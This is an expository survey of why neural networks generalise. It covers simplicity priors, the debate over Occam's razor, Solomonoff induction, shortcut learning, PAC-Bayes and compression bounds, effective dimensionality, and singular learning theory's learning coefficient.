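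The main evidence that real targets are simple comes from Goldblum and colleagues, who compressed real labels with trained classifiers. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can store that label in about log2(1/p) bits. A label with ten possible values normally takes 3.3 bits, but only 0.15 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 90%. The total size of the encoded labels and the compressed classifier is an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. Besides image labels, they compressed labels from tabular datasets, in most cases to well below the normal size.

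Goldblum and colleagues also fed tables, such as records of airline delays, into convolutional networks designed for photographs, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks still generalised, although the data had no spatial structure. In further tests, both GPT-3 and language models with random weights gave simple number sequences higher probability than complex ones. The researchers conclude that data from very different fields all have low complexity, so a single flexible learner that prefers simple solutions can handle many of them.

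They support this with a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every classifier h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K(h) is the length of the shortest self-contained program for h, and the test error is the error rate on new data. If a classifier has a 10,000-bit program and fits 50,000 examples perfectly, its test error is at most about 26%, with 99% confidence, however many parameters it has.

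The bound is a special case of a theorem that holds for any prior fixed before the data arrive, so it does not prove that simpler classifiers generalise better. The general theorem has ln(1/P(h)) where the bound has K(h) ln 2. A prior that favoured an arbitrary set of long, irregular programs would give those programs equally good guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to the whole family of such bounds. The bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are probable under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data.

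### The dispute over Occam's razor

Sterkenburg and colleagues trace the problem to a change in what "simple" describes. In classical learning theory, it describes a class of models with low capacity, and the guarantee for such a class holds whatever the true distribution of the data. The guarantee applies equally to a small class of very complicated models. A short description does not ensure low capacity, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but infinite capacity. Recent explanations of deep learning rely on the simplicity of the one function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

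How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. Suppose a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f1(x) = x, but f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and at 0 f1 gives 0 while f2 gives 9. f1 belongs to the class of straight lines a1x + a0, and f2 belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a1x + a0. Each class contains 361 functions, so capacity gives no reason to prefer either. In a programming language with f2 as a basic operation, f1 would even be the more complicated function, since one would have to write it as f2(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

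The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so a string's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter, however long the string is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, answers that this helps only in the long run, because for any particular string one can choose two languages that give it arbitrarily different complexities. For functions with 128 outputs, a 128-bit interpreter is long enough to cancel the whole difference in complexity between the simplest function and the most complex.

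If simplicity does help, something outside the learner has to explain why. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several candidates:

- The world itself may be simple. They find this hard to believe as a general claim about reality. Inferring it from the success of machine learning would also be circular if the aim is to explain that success.
- People may make the data simple by the way they select, measure and label them. This fits curated datasets better than text gathered from the internet.
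- Particular kinds of data may have structure that suits particular networks. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue this for natural images, whose statistics follow regular scaling laws. It is the best supported of these explanations, but it replaces a general principle with separate studies of each field.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the best-known attempt to keep a general principle. It predicts the next item in a sequence by averaging the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Mingard and colleagues note that their networks resemble it, since they also include every hypothesis but give exponentially more weight to simple ones.

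Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to this theory's guarantee of success. Suppose program i has weight w_i. The average then gives any sequence at least w_i times the probability that program i gives it. If loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the probability given to the observed sequence, the average loses at most log2(1/w_i) more than program i. A program with weight 1/1,024, for example, can be at most 10 bits ahead, however long the sequence. This proof works for any positive weights, so the guarantee requires every program to have some weight but doesn't require short ones to have more. The full average is also impossible to compute, and no computable approximation is guaranteed to succeed on every computable pattern.

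Ebtekar and colleagues defend universal induction but concede much of this. They ask what the data in Goldblum and colleagues' argument are simple relative to, and why. They argue that past success doesn't answer this, because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning from past problems. The same limit applies to evolution, since a population of creatures that starts out uniformly distributed over all functions does no better than chance on each new test, however many tests its ancestors survived.

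Their own proposal replaces simplicity with accessibility. They measure a program's length on a computer that already has access to everything the learner knows, such as a snapshot of the internet. A long program that anyone can download then counts as short. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction on this computer by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacks. No procedure can generate such information from nothing, so no realistic predictor does much better.

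This answers the objection about language by letting the learner's knowledge determine the language, but the guarantee is only relative and, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, does not ensure accurate predictions. In a world of random labels, no method, including Solomonoff induction, would do better than guessing. The theorem also assumes unlimited computing time, and they regard the evidence that neural networks approximate universal induction as preliminary. The theorem may explain why a learner without better information should favour accessible programs, but it does not explain why a network with random weights generalises on CIFAR-10.

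The criticism is more about how much Mingard and colleagues' measurements explain than about the measurements themselves. They measured the simplicity prior by sampling random weights rather than assuming it, and the result might not have matched Lempel-Ziv complexity. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting but calls it only a starting point, because it does not show which data suit the prior. He describes the networks as ReLU networks and does not discuss the tanh experiment, which gives the strongest evidence that the slope of the prior affects generalisation. But that experiment does not answer his question either, because it shows that a steep prior works on simple targets without explaining why the labels people care about are so often simple for a network.

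### When the simplest solution is the wrong one

Training data sometimes allow a solution that is simpler than the intended one. If grass appears in every photograph of a cow and in no others, a classifier can fit the labels by detecting grass, which researchers call a shortcut. Under a prior proportional to 2^−K, where K is a function's complexity in bits, a shortcut that is 20 bits simpler than the intended function is about a million times as probable. More photographs of cows on grass do not change this ratio, because both functions fit them, and a steeper prior favours the shortcut even more.

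In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues used synthetic datasets to show that an excessive preference for simplicity contributes to poor generalisation when the test data differ in kind from the training data, and to vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes the opposite preference for hard problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work probably relies on a shortcut, even if it passes a test on held-out data. The paper therefore uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If the network does well on a supposedly hard dataset, the dataset probably contains one.

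A preference for simplicity can also be too strong when the true function is complex. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Damien Teney and colleagues let an outer training process design the activation function for each task. On image tasks, it produced functions nearly identical to ReLU and its smooth variant GeLU, so the standard preference was already close to the best. On several other tasks, the new activation functions did better and gave the network a prior of higher complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention tabular data as one example. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' results on tables, since a network can generalise well even if its preference for simplicity is stronger than ideal.

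The best strength for this preference varies even among image tasks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the preference in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They smoothed the activation functions in some versions and rescaled the layer normalisation in others. They measured the preference by how strongly the output responds to coarse features of an image compared with fine detail. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a new task).

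With stronger smoothing, one version's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets of the same kind rose from 90.74% to 92.05%. But its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack, which uses the network's gradients to choose small pixel changes, fell from 41.21% to 26.59%. On wildlife-camera photographs, the same version did best with less smoothing, and a transformer version did best with a slightly weaker preference for simple functions than the original model had.

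The fall in robustness may have more than one cause, since smoother activations can also give an attacker more useful gradients. But accuracy also fell, from 15.56% to 3.64%, under an attack that does not use gradients. All these models started from pretrained weights, so the results concern the preference of a trained model rather than the prior that random weights create.

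## Measuring the effective hypothesis space

The tanh networks showed that a steep prior can restrict complexity much as a hard limit would. Learning theory can quantify this restriction. The resulting guarantee about performance on new data depends on the prior probability of the functions that fit the training data, regardless of how many other functions the network can express.

### Forbidding functions or making them improbable

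Convolutional networks must apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they cannot learn different detectors for different places.

Wilson's high-order polynomial has only a soft one, its penalty on high powers. Training minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 32,768 on x^15. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that expects coefficients to shrink as the power rises.

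Wilson compared this model, at order 15, with unpenalised polynomials of orders 2 and 15. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the better of the other two on three problems of different complexity, across a range of training-set sizes.

In an example from Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), the marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of intermediate order, which seems to favour small models. Wilson attributes this to a prior that gives every coefficient the same spread, under which a high-order polynomial rarely produces anything like the data. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients, the marginal likelihood could be highest for a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

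### From counting functions to weighing them

The simplest error bound counts functions. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H that someone fixed before seeing the data. A function with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such function in H fits is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of functions. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the data satisfies

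error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, so ln|H| could be as high as 22 million. With m = 10,000, the bound is about 2,218. This bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The counting argument divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all functions. If each function f is instead assigned a share of δ × P(f), the same steps give a bound with ln(1/P(f)) in place of ln|H|. The guarantee is stronger for functions with higher P(f), but no function is ruled out.

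This version still charges the learner for singling out one function. When many functions fit, a learner that draws one at random from the posterior has not used the data to choose among them, and the bound can reflect this. The argument takes four steps:

1. A function f with error ε(f) fits a random training set with probability (1 − ε(f))^m. Give f a score of 1/(1 − ε(f))^m if it fits and 0 if it does not. Its average score over training sets is then 1 (or 0 if f is always wrong).
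2. The average score of all functions, weighted by the prior, therefore also has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Only functions that fit have a non-zero score, and their total prior probability is P(S). Dividing by P(S) turns the prior average into a posterior average, which is at most 1/(δ × P(S)) for all but a share δ of training sets.
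4. By Markov's inequality again, a function drawn from the posterior scores above 1/(γ × δ × P(S)) with probability at most γ.

Taking logarithms gives a bound in which ln(1/P(S)) has replaced ln|H|. It belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove a version for two-class problems by another route, which makes it slightly looser:

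−ln(1 − error) < (ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (m − 1)

For small errors, the left-hand side is almost equal to the error. The table compares three cases with m = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.05.

| Case | Logarithm that enters the bound | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all settings of a million 32-bit parameters | 22,180,710 | 2,218 (vacuous) |
| P(S) = 2^−200 | 139 | 1.5% |
| P(S) = 2^−10,000 | 6,931 | 50% |

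The last row corresponds to random labels. There are 2^10,000 ways to put 10,000 inputs into two classes, so P(S) averages 2^−10,000 over them. For a typical random labelling, the bound is therefore no better than guessing, although the network and its prior are the same as before.

We can treat 1/P(S) as the size of the effective hypothesis space. Guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until a draw fits the training data, takes about 1/P(S) attempts. This amounts to choosing from a list of roughly 1/P(S) functions that was fixed before the data arrived. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this list as an effective hypothesis class, to which the ordinary counting bound applies. If P(S) = 2^−200, the list has about 2^200 entries, but specifying one takes only about 200 bits, compared with 32 million bits for a parameter setting.

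P(S) also measures how well the prior predicts the labels one at a time. It is the product of each label's posterior probability given the labels before it, so ln(1/P(S)) grows quickly while predictions are poor and slowly once they are good. Valle-Pérez and Louis use this to show that the bound is close to the best possible when error falls as m^−α, where m is the training-set size and α is between 0 and 1. For large m, the bound is then a constant multiple of the true average error. If the predictions do not vary too much, the constant is 1/(1 − α), so the bound is twice the error when α is 0.5.

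The bound was tested on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It tracked how error changed with the dataset, the amount of training data and the architecture, but could not capture the effects of width or the optimiser. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) similarly suggests comparing fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers by their marginal likelihood on a given dataset, but identifies computing this likelihood as the obstacle.

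### How many parameters the data determine

David MacKay's Occam factor is the share of a model's prior parameter range that remains after the data arrive. If a model has one parameter, which the prior spreads evenly over a range of width 10, and only a range of width 0.1 fits the data well, the Occam factor is 0.1/10, or 1/100. The marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood at the best fit times this factor. A flexible model may therefore fit better than a rigid one but have a lower marginal likelihood, if it fits well only at precise parameter settings.

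With many parameters, one can approximate the loss near a good setting by a quadratic bowl. The bowl has a set of independent directions, and the eigenvalue λi measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in direction i. Let the prior be normal with variance 1/α in every direction. The data then narrow the plausible range in direction i by a factor of √(α/(λi + α)). The effective number of parameters, which Wilson calls effective dimensionality, is

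N_eff = Σ λi / (λi + α)

Each term is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if they leave it to the prior. Here is an example with α = 1:

| Eigenvalue λi | λi/(λi + 1) | Remaining share of the prior width |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.032 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| All five | sum: 2.5 | product: 0.0022 |

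The model has five parameters, but its effective number of parameters is 2.5. Its Occam factor is about 1/450, not counting the further penalty that applies if the best setting is far from the centre of the prior. Adding a million parameters with λ = 0 would not change either number.

Adding parameters to a network can lower its effective number of parameters. In experiments by Wesley Maddox and colleagues (2020), cited by Wilson, the effective number after training rose with network size until the network could just fit the training data. In larger networks, it fell together with the test error.

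However, N_eff is a property of a parameter setting, not of the function it computes. Take the model f(x) = abx, one training example with x = 1 and target 1, and the loss (ab − 1)²/2. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function. At these minima, the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. With α = 1, N_eff is therefore 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second. A quadratic also approximates the loss poorly near many minima of neural networks. The learning coefficient is more suitable there, as it measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered.

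### Narrow networks inside wide ones

If some small network could have produced the labels, we can derive a lower bound on P(S). In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) call this small network the "teacher" and the wide network that learns from the labels the "student". Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, all equally probable under the prior.

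For example, a teacher might have 100 inputs, five hidden units and one output, and a student 1,000 hidden units, both without biases. If Q = 4, each weight takes two bits. The student computes the teacher's function if its first five hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 995 are zero. The weights into those 995 units can take any value, so only 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights need particular values. Random weights therefore compute the teacher's function with probability p of at least 4^−1,500, or 2^−3,000. Every network that computes this function fits the training data, so P(S) is at least p.

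Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random student that fits m examples has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

For an error of 10% and δ = 0.05, this requires about 21,000 examples. Counting all 101,000 of the student's weights would require 1.4 million, and counting the teacher's 505 weights would require about 7,000.

Deeper students need more data unless their design makes it easy to switch units off. Suppose the teacher has ten units in each of two successive hidden layers and the student has 1,000. The teacher has 100 weights between these layers and the student has a million. In a plain student, each of the ten useful units in the second layer needs zero weights from the 990 unused units in the first. Together with the teacher's 100 weights, this fixes 10,000 weights, the geometric mean of 100 and a million. If each unit also has a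 scale parameter that multiplies its weighted input, as in some normalisation methods, setting that parameter to zero can switch the unit off. The student then has to fix only 2,100 parameters, which are the teacher's 100 weights and two parameters for each of the student's 1,000 units. The sample size depends mainly on the teacher only if the student has such scaling and is not too wide.

Nobody knows how small a teacher network can be and still correctly label a real dataset. Buzaglo and colleagues used the ImageNet test errors of two ResNets to work out how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match. Matching ResNet-18's error of about 30% would require a teacher with one-eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters. Matching ResNet-50's error of about 25% would require one with one-twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 parameters. They could not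 check whether such teachers exist, because training narrow networks directly often fails even when good weights exist. The theorem also applies only to random networks that fit the data and does not cover training with SGD.

A 2026 result removes most of the dependence on the student's width. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks of fixed depth with binary inputs, whose output is the average of N hidden units. Random contributions largely cancel in such an average, so the prior probability of coming within a given squared error of a target falls exponentially with N. They therefore measure the target's complexity by the cost per unit:

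s = −(1/N) × ln(prior probability of a squared error of at most ε), as N grows

They prove that an infinitely wide network can learn a target from an amount of data polynomial in the number of inputs if and only if a network with polynomial width and polynomial-size weights can compute it accurately. Both conditions hold exactly when s is polynomial.

The proof turns a small network into a wide one by replacing each unit with many slightly noisy copies, which uses up only a limited amount of prior probability per unit. It shrinks a wide network by keeping a sample of representative units and filling in the directions that the data barely affect with fresh random values. The resulting small network gives nearly the same output as the wide one on every input. Shrinking is essential because the total penalty, N × s, grows without limit, so a bound based on it would become vacuous for very wide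 networks. The proof applies the error bound to the small network instead.

This limit behaves differently from the Gaussian process that describes wide networks under the usual scaling. Vaintrob and Hänni note that fixed-kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parity functions, although small networks can compute them. Their theorem covers a form of Bayesian sampling that weights parameters by how well they fit the data. It does not show that gradient descent would find the same solutions, or that the amount of data needed would be practical.

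### Bounds for trained networks

To apply PAC-Bayes to a trained network, researchers usually choose a distribution Q around the solution that training found. The bound contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q is the exact posterior over functions that fit the training data, the divergence equals ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the total prior probability of those functions.

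Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first widely noted non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised networks in 2017. They used a normal distribution around the trained weights and adjusted it to make the bound as tight as possible. If the prior P is a normal distribution centred on zero and both distributions have standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². If the squared weights sum to 100, the divergence is 5,000 when σ = 0.1 and 500,000 when σ = 0.01. A network whose weights tolerate more noise can use a larger σ and therefore gets a tighter bound. On MNIST, the bounds were non-vacuous for real labels and vacuous for random ones.

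Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that these guarantees cover the average error of networks with noisy weights, not the error of the trained network itself. They also prove that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over parameters. The divergence over parameters also counts differences between parameter settings that compute the same function.

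Another approach is to compress a trained network, then put the compressed network's training error and file size in bits into a bound like that of Goldblum and colleagues. In 2018, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used this approach to obtain a non-vacuous but very loose bound for ImageNet. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Wilson reports that the same group later extended such guarantees to language models with billions of parameters, and that some bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can be easier to compress.

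To describe a fine-tuned model, we only need to encode the change in its weights, provided the base model was fixed before the training examples arrived. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program verified as correct. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first copy's accuracy, and its update was on average about 15,000 times as compressible as the first copy's.

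With the 456,285 mathematics questions they used, their formula would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points for an update of 5,000 bits, and by almost 400 points for an update of a million 16-bit numbers. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the student, and only on new questions from the same source. It also requires the base model to be independent of the training questions, so training questions that had appeared in the base model's pretraining data would undermine the guarantee.

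The same reasoning applies to prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) observes that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous. For instance, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has probability e^−1,151 under a uniform prior. With 1,000 examples, the counting bound is 115%. A prior that favoured ordinary text, encoding the prompt at three bits per token, would lower the bound to 21%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) applied compression bounds to language models that act as judges, with a form of PAC-Bayes bound that earlier compression work on language models had not used.

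### Whether a bound explains generalisation

If the aim is only to certify a model, a test set usually works better than these bounds. Zhu and colleagues note that, for data from a new source, the complexity penalty disappears when the labelled examples played no part in choosing the model. The same is true of an ordinary test set. With 4,096 fresh questions and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2 percentage points, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 6–11%. The bounds are therefore scientifically interesting mainly for what they help explain.

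Wilson argues that these bounds explain a great deal. They show in what sense a huge network is simple, and they distinguish real labels from random ones, which Zhang and colleagues had demanded of any adequate measure of generalisation. But as he stresses, the prior in the bound need not be the one the network uses. A tight bound therefore shows that training found a compressible solution, but not why. The student in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, because the bound does not account for the much larger search that produced the first copy. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), which Wilson wrote with Lotfi and others, concludes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only limited connections to generalisation and to the marginal likelihood.

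Valle-Pérez and Louis propose a stricter test, which requires an explanatory bound to rise and fall with the true error when the data, training set size, architecture or optimiser changes. Some published bounds fail because they increase with more training data while the true error falls. The marginal-likelihood bound tracks the error across changes in data, training set size and architecture, and it uses the prior that random weights create instead of one chosen to make the bound tight. It is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than a file size, provided that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as posterior sampling.

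SGD need not match posterior sampling closely. In the example with P(S) = 2^−200, lowering γ from 0.05 to 2^−100 raises the error bound only from 1.5% to 2.2%. Functions with a larger error then have a total posterior probability of at most 2^−100. If SGD returned each function at most 2^90 times as often as posterior sampling does, it would return one of these functions with probability below 1 in 1,000. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that a fully rigorous guarantee would need an analysis of how SGD moves through parameter space.

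## The volume of parameter space around a solution

The marginal likelihood adds up the prior probability of every function that fits the data. Finding out which solution a Bayesian learner favours requires comparing the volumes of parameter space around individual solutions. The quadratic approximation behind MacKay's Occam factor can estimate these volumes for models with a single isolated best parameter setting, but neural networks rarely have one.

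### Where the quadratic bowl fails

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and a small step in any direction of parameter space changes the predictions measurably. A model that fails either condition is singular.

In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, every setting on the curve ab = 1 computes the same function. If the target slope is 1, the loss is therefore lowest along the whole curve, not at a single point. Larger networks have many more directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. For example, the weights leading into a unit that is switched off can change without affecting the output.

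The quadratic approximation can fail even after we discount the flat directions. Suppose the target slope is 0, so that the loss is proportional to a²b². At a = b = 0, all the second derivatives are zero, so the effective number of parameters, N_eff, is also zero, as if the data placed no constraint on the weights. But the loss rises as soon as both weights move away from zero.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning in such models, and set it out in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009).

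### The learning coefficient

The theory replaces curvature with volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly as the permitted loss falls, so more of the parameter space is near-optimal.

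Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with the loss a²b² for a and b between −1 and 1. The table compares it with the ordinary bowl a² + b².

| Permitted loss ε | Area where a² + b² ≤ ε | Area where a²b² ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

For the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For a²b², the region is a cross along the two axes with area 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Both models have two parameters, but at ε = 0.0001 the cross covers about 700 times as much of the square as the disc does.

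A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often much less. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss a²b⁴, which has λ = 1/4. They also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when a small permitted loss is halved.

Unlike N_eff, λ does not depend on how one scales the parameters. For a target slope of 1, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 have different values of N_eff but the same λ of 1/2, because the low-loss region around each is a strip along a curve. The strip is narrower at the second setting, which changes only the constant c. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters λ.

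Watanabe defined the learning coefficient λ for the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues measure the volume only within a small ball around one trained parameter setting, which gives the local learning coefficient.

### The trade-off between loss and volume

The volume around a solution matters to a Bayesian learner through the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For a network that outputs probabilities, let L be the average loss on n training examples, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The parameter setting w then gives all n answers together the probability e^(−nL(w)). Averaging this over the prior within a region and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy F. Watanabe proved that for large n

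F ≈ n × L(w\*) + λ ln n

where w\* is the best setting in the region. The first term is the total loss at that setting.

The second term penalises a region more when less of it fits well. With n examples, the data cannot clearly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by much less than 1/n, so all settings within about 1/n of the minimum remain plausible. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the penalty, λ ln n. The formula omits a ln ln n term, which depends on the multiplicity, and a constant, which includes the prior probability of the region.

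The size of the penalty shows why λ has to be far below d/2 in a useful network. Taken at face value, the formula gives a regular model with a million parameters a penalty of 500,000 × ln 50,000, or about 5.4 million, for learning from 50,000 examples. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a total log loss of only about 115,000 on the same examples.

The learning coefficient λ also determines the expected error. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior gives an expected excess loss on new data of approximately λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.005.

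A region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F). This leads to abrupt changes as data accumulate, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the penalty only in proportion to ln n. Suppose that one region has an average loss 0.001 higher than another's but a learning coefficient lower by 5. Leaving out the smaller terms, the two compare as follows:

| Examples n | Extra loss of the simple region, 0.001n | Extra penalty of the accurate region, 5 ln n | Posterior odds |
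|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 4.5 × 10^15 to 1 for the simple region |
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 60 to 1 for the simple region |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | about even |
| 60,000 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 147 to 1 for the accurate region |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 2.7 × 10^18 to 1 for the accurate region |

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) puts the switch where ln(n)/n falls below the ratio of the loss gap to the gap in λ, which is 0.0002 here. The exact position depends on the terms left out. If the constant term favoured the simple region by 5, the switch would come near 60,000 examples.

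If both regions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ becomes more probable relative to the other as data accumulate, by a factor of n^5 in this example. In the earlier discussion of shortcuts, more data did not change the relative probability of two functions that both fitted, because a whole region of parameter space can compute exactly the same hard labels, so its volume stays fixed. When the outputs are probabilities or real numbers, each new example narrows the range of plausible parameter settings, and does so faster where λ is larger. Levine stresses that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one. A shortcut with a smaller λ would gain on the intended solution for as long as both fitted equally well.

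### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Researchers have exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on λ in three-layer networks with smooth activation functions.

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained weights w\* and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw settings w from a distribution proportional to

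exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w\*|²)

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the draws close to w\*, with γ setting how close. The factor β is 1/ln n, which lets the draws spread more widely than the ordinary posterior would. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w\*)

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, then the density of volume at an excess loss of ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this density by e^(−nβε) gives a distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ recovers λ. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 would mean λ is about 92.

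Lau and colleagues generated the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps on random batches, as SGD does, and adds random noise at each step. They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients of these networks, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters.

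They then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different optimiser settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, although most runs reached nearly zero training loss. Nobody knows the true coefficients of ResNet-18, so only comparisons between similar runs are informative.

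SGLD's accuracy on deep linear networks has no theoretical explanation so far. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for any N above 1. Of the five samplers they compared on networks with known learning coefficients, a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter did best.

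### Language models during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimated coefficient of a language model with about three million parameters as it trained. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between then and step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a pair of attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it there. The researchers found no notable change in the last stage. Training runs from other random initialisations divided into similar stages.

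The coefficient mostly rose, as the trade-off would suggest, but it fell while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. It also fell late in the training of a second, smaller transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Many of that model's normalisation weights went to zero at the time, so its output no longer depended on many other parameters. A lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet accounts for these stages. They also apply Watanabe's theory by analogy, since it describes changes as the number of examples grows, while they measured changes as training continues.

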